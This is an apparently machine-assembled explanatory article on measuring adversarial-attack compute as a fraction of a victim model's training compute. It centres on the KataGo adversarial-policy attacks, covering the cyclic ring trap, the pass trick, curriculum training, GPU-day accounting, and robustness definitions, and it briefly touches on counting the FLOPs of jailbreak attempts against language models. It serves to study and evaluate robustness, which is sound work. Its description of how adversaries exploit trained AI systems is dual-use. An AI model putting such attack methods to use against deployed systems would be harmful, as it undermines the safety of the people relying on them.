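# Attack compute as a fraction of the victim's training compute

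## What the compute ratio measures and why it is reported

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a trained AI system fail. Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeds. Some also report how much computation the attack used, and a few report the compute ratio, which is that amount divided by the computation used to train the system.

The best-known example is an attack on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though amateurs can beat it. It wins because KataGo rates a large ring of its own connected stones as safe until just before the opponent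 captures it.

### The two parts of the ratio

The trained system under attack is the victim, and it stays fixed while the attacker works on it. The adversary is whatever the attacker builds to make the victim fail: in Go a policy, meaning a rule for choosing moves, and elsewhere perhaps a procedure for writing prompts. Then:

compute ratio = attacker's compute ÷ victim's training compute

For the KataGo attack, the ratio is about 0.14, so the victim's training took roughly seven times as much computation as the attack (own calculation).

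Training compute is all the computation used to produce a model. KataGo trains by self-play, which means it plays huge numbers of games against itself and learns from them. For any position, its neural network's main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The training software adjusts the network to bring the move probabilities closer to the moves that a deeper search favours, and the estimate closer to the real results of the games. The improved network then plays the next batch of games.

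Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses each time it makes a move or answers a question. In Go, most of it goes on tree search. Before moving, KataGo follows a tree of possible continuations, favouring moves that have scored well so far or that it has hardly examined, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position and the search adds it to the tree. Each such step is a visit, and after a set number of visits the program tends to play the move it has explored most. More visits make it play better but use more compute. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is about as good as a weak professional with no search and superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. Their main result is against KataGo at 4,096 visits. One pass through the victim's network takes about 3.3 × 10^10 arithmetic operations, so a move at that setting takes roughly 1.4 × 10^14,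 before any saving from evaluations already in memory (own calculation).

The attacker's training compute includes the victim's inference compute, because the adversary trains by playing games against a frozen copy of the victim. This inference compute grows with the number of visits the victim uses.

A FLOP is one floating-point arithmetic operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, gives two ways to estimate how many FLOPs a training run took. The first multiplies the number of operations in a single forward pass through the network by three, to allow for the backward pass that computes the corrections, then by the number of training examples and the number of times the run goes through them. The second multiplies the running time, the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Some measuring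 tools count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while the paper counts it as two. Using one convention for the attack and the other for the victim would make the ratio wrong by a factor of two.

The Go studies measure compute in V100 GPU-days. One V100 GPU-day is a day of work by a V100, an Nvidia chip for training neural networks. GPU-days are easy to read off a log, but they depend on the chip and on how well the software uses it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) prefer FLOPs because the choice of chip and the way a program batches its work can change running time by orders of magnitude without making the attack any harder or easier. In a ratio, the unit cancels if the attack and the victim's training are measured in the same one.

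### What the attacker can see

An attack's compute is hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker had. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities, and studies of attack compute mostly distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the victim's weights, the numbers learned in training, and can compute exactly how changing the input would change the output. With gray-box access, the attacker can run the victim's network on any input and read the result, but cannot see the weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the victim's behaviour, such as the moves it plays or the text it returns.

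The attacker's access to the victim can change the ratio completely. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out that an attacker with a Go program's weights can copy the program. The copy wins half its games against the original and needs no training, so the ratio for a 50% win rate is zero. Both Go studies therefore assume gray-box access. KataGo's weights are public, but Wang and colleagues did not use them and started their adversary from a random network. They also tested the adversary, with no further training, on two other superhuman programs to which it had no gray-box access. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both rates are far lower than its win rate against KataGo, but remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs.

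### Why the cost belongs in the result

Wang and colleagues judged their attack by the adversary's win rate and by the time it needed for training and inference. They included the second measure because an adversary can win often without exploiting any particular weakness in the victim. For example, anyone could train KataGo for longer than the victim had trained, or let it search deeper before each move, and present the resulting wins as an attack.

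Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a low compute ratio does not by itself show that the adversary found a flaw in KataGo, because a better training method could produce a stronger player with a fraction of the compute. An early version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero in this way, after only 513 V100 GPU-days of training with methods several orders of magnitude more efficient than ELF's. The compute ratio for the match against ELF would be very low, even though ELF had simply lost to a better player. Wang and colleagues therefore also look for non-transitivity, a circle of results as in rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. General skill cannot explain such a circle, so together with the win rate and the low compute ratio, it supports the conclusion that the adversary found a flaw.

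Attack compute is reported as a fraction of the victim's training compute because the ratio has a natural reference point. An attacker who uses as much compute as the victim's developers did can, in principle, repeat their work and train an equally strong system, which would win about half its games against the victim. An even score at a ratio of one therefore doesn't require any weakness in the victim. An attack that wins nearly every game at a ratio of 0.14 does far better than one would expect from repeating the developers' work. Tseng and colleagues formalize this reasoning as relative training-compute robustness, a measure based on the adversary that reaches a stated win rate with the least compute.

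### Exploitability

Exploitability is an older measure, from game theory, of how badly a player can fail, and it ignores the effort needed to make the player fail. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play by both sides produces a certain average result, called the value of the game. The best response to a player is the opponent that does best against that player, and exploitability is how much more than the value of the game this opponent gets. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. A trained adversary gives a lower bound, because the best response must do at least as well as any opponent already found. If the two sides take each colour equally often, so that fair play gives each half the wins, an adversary that wins 97% shows an exploitability of at least 0.47, where the maximum is 0.5 (own calculation). The bound is so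 close to the maximum that exploitability gives little further information about such a player. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the extreme case: a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The paper suggests looking at how much training an opponent needs before it can exploit the player, and the compute ratio measures that difficulty.

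### The cryptographer's work factor

Computer security has long measured protection by the effort needed to defeat it. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call this effort the work factor and advise designers to compare it with a likely attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under half a second (own calculation). Modern cryptography states the effort on a logarithmic scale. In NIST's glossary entry for *security strength*, a system that takes 2^N operations to break has a strength of N bits.

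Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They describe two models asked for a defamatory article. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as total failures, although the second took ten times the effort. They propose reporting the FLOPs the attacker uses.

The compute ratio compares the attacker's compute with the defender's, whereas work factors and bits of security are absolute quantities. This makes the ratio worse for judging whether a likely attacker has the resources for the attack, which was Saltzer and Schroeder's concern. One per cent of a training run of 10^25 FLOPs is still 10^23 FLOPs, which would take a machine performing 10^15 operations a second more than three years (own calculation). The ratio does show which side has the easier job. In good cryptography, the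 defender uses almost no compute to make a key, while the attacker faces an infeasible search. In the KataGo case, the attack succeeded with less compute than the defender had used.

Saltzer and Schroeder also noted a difficulty that applies to neural networks. They could calculate the work factor of a password because the attacker tries every combination, but they thought it very hard to estimate reliably how long an attacker would take to find a mistake in a system. Training an adversary is a search for such a mistake, so a published ratio records how much compute one successful search used with one method, relative to the victim's training. This ratio is an upper bound on the smallest fraction an attack needs. A better method could lower the bound at any time, and nobody knows how far it is above the true minimum.

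### Questions to put to a published ratio

The compute ratio means little without the victim's settings and the attack's win rate. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary with 14% of KataGo's training compute and another with just 0.13%. The second adversary provokes KataGo into ending the game too early, and it works only when KataGo searches very little or not at all. A simple rule against early passing stopped it in all of 1,000 games.

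The ratio also depends on what is counted in the numerator. Tseng and colleagues include the training of any earlier model from which an adversary started. This gives a ratio of 467% for their attack on a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Without the older adversary's training, the ratio is about 73% (own calculation). For language models, Ehghaghi and colleagues count the compute used by the victim, any gradient calculations, any helper model that writes prompts, and the model that judges whether an answer counts as a breach. A compute figure for only the successful run leaves out abandoned runs and the researchers' labour.

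The denominator, the victim's training compute, is often the less certain figure. Wang and colleagues estimated that the original KataGo attack used 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later put it at 10%. The adversary and its compute are the same in both ratios, but the later estimate of KataGo's training compute is more than a third higher. Wang and colleagues had deliberately used a lower bound, so their ratio erred on the high side. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that developers of the models in its database often do not report training compute directly, which makes such estimates hard to avoid.

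Comparing one attack's ratio with another's can mislead, because the ratio also depends on how much training the victim had. If KataGo's developers had trained it for twice as long without fixing the weakness, the same adversary's ratio would have been 7% (own calculation), but KataGo would have been no safer. The 467% figure is misleadingly high because that victim had only 563 V100 GPU-days of training, and almost any attack would use a lot of compute by comparison. An ordinary strong opponent can be a better comparison. Tseng and colleagues retrained KataGo to resist attacks and then had the old, unmodified KataGo play against the retrained version. The old version won 66% of the games, having used 77% as much training compute as the victim. An adversary built to beat the victim won 59% with about a third of the old version's training compute.

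## Stating what the attack must achieve

How much compute an attack needs depends on how often the attacker wants to win. Wang and colleagues saved copies of their main KataGo adversary during training. A copy that had used 4.7% of KataGo's training compute won 65% of its games, and a later copy, at 7.6%, won 94%. Either figure could be reported as the compute needed to beat KataGo. Tseng and colleagues avoid having to choose between such figures by fixing the win rate first and then looking for the least compute that reaches it.

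### Training-compute robustness

Take a victim v that uses a fixed amount of inference compute per move. Its p-level training-compute robustness, R_p(v), is the least compute that trains an adversary to beat it in at least a share 1 − p of games, provided that the adversary uses no more inference compute per move than the victim. In symbols:

R_p(v) = minimum of C(a), over adversaries a with W(a, v) ≥ 1 − p and I(a) ≤ I(v)

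Here C(a) is the compute used to train the adversary, W(a, v) is the share of games it wins against the victim, and I is inference compute per move. The minimum runs over a set T of training methods, which includes different algorithms and different settings of the same algorithm.

Here p is the share of games the adversary may fail to win, so the 3% level requires a win rate of 97%. As p shrinks, the required win rate rises, so R_p can only rise or stay the same.

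Relative training-compute robustness is the same quantity divided by the victim's own training compute:

r_p(v) = R_p(v) ÷ C(v)

This is the compute ratio of the adversary that meets the conditions with the least compute. In this notation, the main KataGo result is that r_0.03 is at most about 0.14 at 4,096 visits with gray-box access. A cautious reader might prefer r_0.04, because the 97.3% win rate was measured over 1,000 games and the true rate could be as low as 96% (own calculation).

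The definition includes the victim's inference compute, so KataGo at 4,096 visits and KataGo at ten million visits count as two different victims. They have the same training compute but may differ in robustness. Tseng and colleagues treat the benefit of extra search as a separate property, inference-compute robustness.

### What the definition implies about published ratios

Because nobody can try every method in T, a published ratio is only an upper bound on r_p, and a failed experiment gives no lower bound. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against a retrained KataGo until its progress stalled, at a win rate of 4% against 4,096 visits. Another adversary, with a different training history and about five times the compute, won 59% of its games against the same victim at the same setting, so the first adversary's low win rate did not show that the victim was robust.

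The attacker's access determines which methods belong in T. Copying the victim's weights belongs in T only with white-box access, and it then makes the 50%-level ratio zero. With gray-box access, the 50%-level ratio cannot exceed 1, because the attacker can repeat the victim's training. This limit assumes that the attacker knows the training recipe and that a second run turns out about as well as the first.

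The true gray-box figure may be far below 1. An attacker who can query the victim's network could train a new network to imitate its answers. Each answer takes one pass through the network, whereas KataGo's own training used searches of 600 to 1,500 visits to produce each target. Wang and colleagues raised a related idea, a network trained to predict the victim's moves. They expected training one from scratch to take more than the tens of millions of steps earlier researchers had needed in simpler environments. KataGo itself learned from about 2.9 billion positions, so even a few hundred million would be small by comparison. If imitation works this well, a 50%-level ratio mostly measures how little compute someone needs to copy the victim.

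Copying the victim doesn't help an attacker who wants to win 97% of games, because a copy wins only half. This makes ratios at high win rates more informative, but it also means they can exceed 1. The 467% ratio for the attack on the vision-transformer program is consistent with the definition, because that adversary won 78% of its games and the limit of 1 applies only at a 50% win rate.

### The limit on the adversary's search

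Without the condition on inference compute, an attacker could replace training with search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute per move. At that rate, an agent with 14% of its opponent's training compute could reach an even score without finding any weakness in its opponent, by using about ten times as much compute per move (own calculation).

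The main KataGo adversary stays within the limit. It makes 600 visits before each move, and its search uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. If each visit requires one pass through each network, a move takes about 2 × 10^13 operations, or 15% of what the victim uses at 4,096 visits (own calculation).

The adversary with the 0.13% ratio exceeds the limit. It also made 600 visits per move, but its victim played without search. Without search, KataGo chooses a move with one pass through its network, or at most eight if it averages over rotations and reflections of the board, which takes no more than 2.7 × 10^11 operations. The adversary's own small network uses 4.2 × 10^11 for 600 visits, before counting the passes through the victim's network to simulate its replies (own calculation). Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary at 200 visits and it won every game, but simulating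 the replies alone would still put it far over the limit. The 0.13% figure is therefore not a bound on robustness as Tseng and colleagues later defined it.

### How often an ordinary agent would win

It is hard to judge how remarkable a 97% win rate at a ratio of 0.14 is, because the Go studies give no figure for how often an ordinary player with 14% of KataGo's training compute would have won. The Hex experiments allow a rough estimate.

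Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, the self-play method that KataGo builds on, using boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against one another in about 700 million games, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. A player rated D points above its opponent has an expected share of wins of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Jones then compared the best agents at each level of training compute. Very weak agents gained nothing from a little more compute, and the strongest agents could not improve further because they already played perfectly. Between these two plateaus, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points.

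This can be turned into a formula for win rates. As *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains, Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength, so a rating that rises with the logarithm of compute means that strength rises as a power of compute. With 500 points per tenfold increase and 400 points per tenfold change in the odds, the power is 500 ÷ 400:

odds of winning = (agent's training compute ÷ opponent's training compute)^1.25

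An agent with twice its opponent's compute wins 70% of the time (odds of 2.4 to 1), which Jones rounds to two-thirds. Jones also noticed that a very simple model behaves in much the same way: each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. The odds in that model exactly equal the compute ratio.

The table gives the win rates that these rules imply for an ordinary agent with 14% or 0.13% of its opponent's training compute. The second row uses a steeper slope of 600 points, which Jones got by rating each agent only on its games against one top agent. The last row comes from Go. All the win rates are the author's own calculations.

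| Basis for the estimate | Win rate at 14% | Win rate at 0.13% |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, 500 Elo per tenfold increase | 8% | 0.02% |
| Hex, 600 Elo per tenfold increase | 5% | 0.005% |
| Random-number model | 12% | 0.13% |
| KataGo's own training record | 1.5% to 5% | too far apart to estimate |

For the last row, the KataGo project published ratings for networks saved during a 157-day training run, and the number of GPUs in use. The run took about 6,730 GPU-days and passed 14% of that total around day 29. The network at that point had a rating of about 1,200, against 1,919 for the final one, which implies that the earlier network would win about 1.5% of games between the two. That is probably too low, because the final network gained more than 200 points when the developers reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) near the end of the run. Developers who had only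 14% of the compute would have made the same reduction before they stopped. If we compare two networks from before the reduction, the earlier one trained with 14% of the later one's compute, the earlier one's win rate is about 5%.

All four estimates put the ordinary agent's win rate at 12% or less, so the KataGo adversary's result does not depend on the choice of baseline. Under the Hex formula, an agent would need about 16 times its opponent's training compute to win 97% of games through ordinary strength (own calculation), which is more than a hundred times what the adversary used.

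The vision-transformer attack looks much less impressive by this standard. An ordinary agent would need only about 2.7 times the victim's compute to win 78% of its games, whereas the attack used 4.67 times. On these numbers alone, the attackers might have done as well by training a normal Go program for longer. The evidence that the victim has a flaw is that it loses to the same encirclement as KataGo.

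### Why Hex may not carry over to Go

Jones presents the pattern as a finding about Hex and leaves open whether other games share it, but there is some evidence that they do. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. On a Go forum, in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, KataGo's developer (lightvector) says that Elo grows roughly with the logarithm of learning or computation across many games.

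The slope could be different in Go. By Jones's exchange rate, doubling the compute per move in Hex added about 130 Elo (own calculation), while the KataGo project estimates that doubling a Go program's speed adds 150 to 250. If training compute also adds more Elo in Go, an ordinary agent trained with 14% of the victim's compute would win less often than the Hex formula predicts. KataGo's training record also suggests this.

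The Hex boards were also much smaller than a Go board. A single consumer graphics card could train an agent to play perfectly on the largest of them in under three hours. The formula holds only for agents between the two plateaus. Jones's line also joins the best agents found at each level of compute. KataGo may not fall on such a line, because its developers trained it over several years with changing methods and network sizes.

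The estimates for 0.13% deserve little trust in any game. In Hex, that ratio corresponds to a gap of about 1,440 Elo (own calculation), and nobody measures gaps of that size directly. lightvector explains that a lead of 1,150 points means a chain of six steps in which each player beats the next by about three games to one, not that the top player would beat the bottom one by 750 to one.

Finally, the formula assumes that the victim's developers used their compute to improve ordinary playing strength. The unmodified KataGo had 77% of the retrained version's compute, so the Hex formula predicts a win rate of 42% against that version (own calculation), but the actual rate was 66%. Tseng and colleagues had used the extra compute to make the retrained version resist attacks, and its total includes the compute used to train the adversaries it practised against.

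### Separating an exploit from better training

An agent can beat the baseline by a wide margin without exploiting anything, as an early version of KataGo did against ELF OpenGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, gives the training compute as about 74 GPU-years for ELF and 1.4 for KataGo, so KataGo used about 2% as much (own calculation). The two programs had networks of the same size, and in a 400-game match where both searched 1,600 positions per move, KataGo won 239 games, or 60%. The Hex formula would give an agent with that compute ratio a win rate below 1%.

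The match shows that ELF's relative training-compute robustness at the 41% level is at most about 2%. This bound is valid because the definition covers any adversary that wins with little training compute, including one that is simply a better player. Wu estimates that KataGo reduced training compute by a factor of about 50, less than the several orders of magnitude that Wang and colleagues credit it with.

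The non-transitivity test detects this case by looking for a rock-paper-scissors cycle among the adversary, the victim and a third player, the baseline. Elo ratings rule out such a cycle because under Elo the odds multiply along a chain. If the adversary wins 97% of games against the victim, its odds are about 32 to 1, and if the victim wins 90% against the baseline, its odds are 9 to 1. The adversary should then beat the baseline with odds of about 290 to 1 (own calculation). If it loses to the baseline, its strategy must work specifically against the victim.

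More efficient training makes a player stronger against everyone, so it doesn't produce a circle of players who each beat the next. ELF won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's early network was even stronger. No human baseline could complete the circle by beating KataGo in ordinary play.

The cyclic adversary, which wins by encircling KataGo's ring of stones, lost to one of the researchers, a Go novice. It then played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the adversary's search treated human opponents as if they were KataGo and so predicted their replies badly. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since their adversaries did poorly even against other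 versions of KataGo.

A circle by itself is weak evidence. Bill Spight, another Go player in the same forum discussion, points out that circles are not uncommon among human players, because skill has several dimensions. The KataGo circle is unusual because a beginner-level program beats a superhuman one nearly every time. It also matters that the baseline players had not prepared for the adversary. If they had, the circle might have reflected a weakness in the adversary rather than in KataGo.

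The test can also miss a real exploit if the adversary plays Go well enough to beat the baseline too, because no circle would appear. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by starting their adversary from a random network, partly to push it towards finding weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger player.

Tseng and colleagues propose another criterion, human robustness, which doesn't require the adversary to be weak. Suppose an observer who knows how the game will go can have a person of ordinary skill take over from the victim at any point. The victim lacks human robustness if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. In the encirclement attacks, an amateur who took over in time would capture the small group inside the ring and save the game. The criterion attributes the loss to a mistake in the victim's own play, but someone who understands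 Go has to study the games to find it.

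## Calculating the ratio from hardware records: the KataGo attack

Wang and colleagues published the numbers behind the 14% figure for the KataGo attack, so anyone can repeat the calculation. They logged how long they used each type of GPU for the adversary, so the numerator, the attack's compute, is close to a measurement. For the denominator, they had hardware records for less than half of KataGo's training and had to estimate the rest.

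### Converting the attacker's GPU-days

The researchers trained the cyclic adversary, which wins by encircling KataGo's ring of stones, on four types of Nvidia GPU. KataGo's training records are in V100 GPU-days, and none of the four was a V100, so the researchers had to convert their GPU time to that unit. Most of the training compute went to playing games against the victim, so they measured how fast each type of GPU generated such games. They calculated that one A6000 GPU-day equaled 1.704 V100 GPU-days, and they stated the speeds of the other three types relative to the A6000.

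| GPU | Days used | Speed relative to an A6000 | V100 GPU-days (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 61.8 | 0.627 | 66 |
| A6000 | 348.6 | 1 | 594 |
| A100, 40 GB | 299.7 | 1.669 | 852 |
| A100, 80 GB | 222.9 | 1.873 | 711 |
| Total | 932.9 | | about 2,223 |

The published total is 2,223.2 V100 GPU-days. Without the conversion, the attack would appear to have taken 933 GPU-days, and the ratio would be below 6% (own calculation). Any error in the conversion rate between the A6000 and the V100 changes the ratio proportionally, because only the attacker's compute was converted. If the rate were 10% too high, the true ratio would be about 12.7% instead of 14% (own calculation).

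The rates apply to these GPUs running this software, and they can differ widely from what the chips could do. Tseng and colleagues ran part of their later work on H100s, which are much newer and more powerful chips. They hadn't tuned their software for the H100, and it generated only 0.369 times as much data per day as an A6000, so a day on an H100 counts as about 0.63 V100 GPU-days in their accounting (own calculation). A count based on the chips' peak speeds would have given several times more attack compute for the same day.

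### Estimating KataGo's training compute

KataGo's training had two phases. In the first, which its developer calls the third major run, it trained on private hardware for 157 days. The project's documentation gives 28 V100s for 14 days, 36 for 24 days and 46 for 119 days:

14 × 28 + 24 × 36 + 119 × 46 = 6,730 V100 GPU-days

In the second phase, volunteers generated the games on their own computers. Wang and colleagues had no hardware records for this phase, but they did know how much training data it produced. KataGo's developers count data in rows, where a row is one position together with the results the network should learn to predict from it. The best network of the first phase had learned from 1,229,425,124 rows and the victim, a network from 2022, from 2,898,845,681. Wang and colleagues assumed that compute grew in proportion:

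6,730 × 2,898,845,681 ÷ 1,229,425,124 ≈ 15,869 V100 GPU-days

The paper gives 15,881 GPU-days. The researchers may have used a slightly earlier network's row count of 1,228,401,921, which gives a total within one GPU-day of theirs (own calculation). The discrepancy is less than 0.1%, so the ratio is still 14.0% (2,223.2 ÷ 15,881).

Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound because they think a volunteer's row took more compute, on average, than a row from the first phase. The volunteers ran only large networks, while the first phase began with small ones, which need less compute to run. The volunteers' programs also used more visits per search. KataGo mixes full searches, which produce its best training data, with shorter searches that move the game along. For most of the first phase, full searches used 1,000 visits and shorter ones used 200. The volunteers started with 1,500 and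 250.

The researchers note that the bound could be wrong because KataGo caches the network's evaluations. It doesn't have to evaluate a position again if it already searched that position on the previous turn or reaches it by a different order of moves. KataGo's developer told them that the cache typically saves 20% to 50% of the compute for a search. If it saved much more in the second phase than in the first, a volunteer's row might have taken less compute than a row from the first phase. Wang and colleagues assumed that the larger networks and deeper searches outweighed any such effect, but they did not measure it.

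### Why a later estimate gives 10%

Tseng and colleagues estimated that training the same victim took 21,681 GPU-days. They kept the figure of 6,730 GPU-days for the first phase and changed only the estimated compute per row of volunteer-generated data, in two ways.

First, they ignored the opening 38.5 days of the first phase, when KataGo was generating data with smaller networks. In the remaining 118.5 days, 46 V100s produced about 761 million rows, or one row per 0.62 seconds of V100 time. The average over the whole phase was 0.47 seconds (own calculation). Then they added 25% for the volunteers' deeper searches.

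| Assumed cost of a volunteer's row | V100 seconds per row | KataGo's total in V100 GPU-days | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole first phase (Wang and colleagues) | 0.47 | 15,869 | 14.0% |
| Average of its last 118.5 days | 0.62 | 18,691 | 11.9% |
| The same plus 25% for deeper search (Tseng and colleagues) | 0.77 | 21,681 | 10.3% |
| The same plus 50% for deeper search | 0.93 | 24,671 | 9.0% |

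The author calculated the second and fourth rows and all the seconds-per-row figures. Tseng and colleagues describe the 25% as a crude estimate. It matches the increase from 200 to 250 visits in the smaller searches, but visits in full searches rose by 50%. If the mix of the two stayed the same, the true increase is between 25% and 50%.

The later estimate of KataGo's training compute depends on how much search compute the cache saved. If it saved only 20% in the first phase and 50% in the second, the worst case for the lower bound, the estimate by the figures above falls to about 16,100 GPU-days, still just above the lower bound of 15,881. At the opposite extreme, the estimate rises to about 30,700 GPU-days and the ratio falls to 7% (own calculation). The 10% figure is the better estimate of the ratio, and 14% is a reasonable ceiling.

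### Why 14% of the compute bought under 2% of the games

The cyclic adversary played about 1.01 million games in training, and KataGo played 56.6 million. The ratio looks very different depending on whether one counts games, training steps or compute. (Training steps count a position each time the network learns from it.)

| Adversary | Share of KataGo's games | Share of its training steps | Share of its training compute |
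|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 1.8% | 4.6% | 14.0% |
| Pass | 0.16% | 0.29% | 0.13% |

The pass adversary tricks KataGo into ending the game too early. Each of its games took about 19 seconds of V100 time, compared with about 24 seconds for a game in KataGo's own training and about 190 seconds for a game by the cyclic adversary (own calculations).

The cyclic adversary's games took a lot of compute because of how it trained. It began as a random network, which would have lost almost every game to a strong victim and learned little. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. The curriculum started with an early, small KataGo network playing without search and moved up through ten later networks to the final victim. It then increased the final victim's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, mostly by doubling. The adversary advanced to the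 next stage when it won more than half its games, or more than 75% once the final victim had begun to search.

Each doubling of the victim's search increases the compute per game, but the first few add little because the adversary's own search also uses a lot of compute. If each of the adversary's 600 visits per move needs one pass through each network, the victim's network accounts for 98% of the compute in that search, because it takes 48 times as many operations per pass as the adversary's small network (own calculation). The table's figures, also the author's own calculations, use this assumption and leave out the cache.

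| Victim's visits per move | Adversary's compute per move ÷ victim's | Cost of one move by each side (no search = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 610 | 1 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 4,096 | 0.15 | 7.7 |
| 131,072 | 0.005 | 215 |

Up to 256 visits, the victim's search increases the compute for a game by less than half. Beyond about 600 visits, the victim's search uses more compute than the adversary's, and each further doubling of visits nearly doubles the total.

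The early part of the curriculum took even less compute, because the first victims were small networks. Tseng and colleagues list a copy of the adversary saved after 227 million of its 545 million training steps, when it could first beat the final victim without search. By then it had done 42% of the steps but used only 164 V100 GPU-days, or 7% of its total training compute (own calculation).

The middle column gives a second compute ratio, for inference, which at 4,096 visits happens to be close to the training ratio. This figure is rough, and would be about 8% if only half of the adversary's visits needed the victim's network. Counting only the adversary's own network would give 0.3%, which is far too low because the attacker has to run both networks.

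Wang and colleagues also tried a more accurate search, in which the adversary simulates the victim's full search at each predicted reply instead of running a single pass through its network. This raised the win rate, but took too much compute for them to test at high visit counts. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, it would need about 600 times the victim's compute per move (own calculation). Simulating only part of the victim's search is more practical. Against a victim with a million visits, they calculate that simulating 100 visits per reply would add about 60,000 visits per move, or 6% of what the victim uses.

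### How the win rate rose with compute

The table shows how often saved copies of the cyclic adversary beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo used the rule against early passing in these tests, so that the adversary could not win with the older trick.

| V100 GPU-days | Ratio, earlier estimate of KataGo's compute | Ratio, later estimate | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 1.0% | 0.8% | near 0% |
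| 749.6 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 64.6% |
| 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 5.6% | 94% |
| 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 10.3% | 95.7% |

The author calculated the ratios in the first row and the middle two in the later-estimate column. The win rate in the first row comes from a Go expert on the team, who reviewed sample games from about that stage. The adversary was already winning consistently against KataGo without search, but by a different method from the later ring attack. It surrounded large groups that were about to run out of empty neighbouring points, and these groups often did not form a ring. KataGo could save such a group until the last move, so even a moderate search was enough to reveal the danger. The ring attack became the adversary's main strategy at around 270 million steps, but for a long time its traps were too short to fool a victim that searched. Towards the end of training, the adversary began to set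 traps in which KataGo made its fatal mistake several moves before the capture, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits climbed quickly.

The last 1,017 GPU-days, nearly half of the total, raised the win rate at 4,096 visits by only 1.7 percentage points. Even 1,000 games with each copy would be too few to show that this difference was real (own calculation). By the end, though, the adversary was training against victims that searched far more deeply, and its final version won 72% of its games against KataGo at ten million visits. An attacker interested only in 4,096 visits could have stopped at 7.6% of the victim's training compute, so this victim's relative training-compute robustness, r_0.06, is at most about 0.076.

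Several correct figures for the attack are in circulation because they describe adversaries trained with different amounts of compute. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), a summary for a wider audience, leads with an adversary that won 94% of its games and used 8% of KataGo's training compute. The introduction to an earlier version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives "less than 5%" for a less-trained adversary, which won about 78% of its games when KataGo used 2,048 visits. The 97% win rate usually quoted with the 14% figure comes from 1,000 games between the final adversary and KataGo without the passing rule.

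### The pass adversary

The 0.13% ratio is easy to reproduce. The pass adversary trained for 12.0 A6000 GPU-days, equivalent to 20.4 V100 GPU-days. Its curriculum had six KataGo networks, from one about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training to the final victim. None of them used search, so the adversary's compute grew linearly with its training steps. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the final victim playing without search.

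A small amount of search stopped the attack. KataGo lost 15% of games at 8 visits per move, and the adversary could not beat it at 32 visits or more. Giving the adversary more search did not help. Accurately simulating KataGo's search raised the adversary's win rate at 8 visits to 88%, but the adversary won 8% of games at 16 visits.

The rule against early passing lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside territory that is certain to be its own. With this rule, KataGo beat the pass adversary in all 1,000 games. The rule required no training and barely changed KataGo's strength. The version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 when both used 2,048 visits. A few lines of code were therefore enough to defeat an attack that used 0.13% of the victim's training compute, although the cyclic adversary still beat KataGo with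 the rule in place.

An attacker could have some success with even less than 0.13%. Wang and colleagues also wrote simple players that involved no training. One places stones at random around the edge of the board and passes when that would win the game. Playing white, it won 45% of its games against the final victim without search. The network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, also without search, lost every game to this player and to another that chose legal moves at random. The compute ratio for beating that network without search is zero, and the attacker needs neither its weights nor access to its evaluations. At 4 visits or more, these scripted players did badly against both networks.

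### What the numerator leaves out

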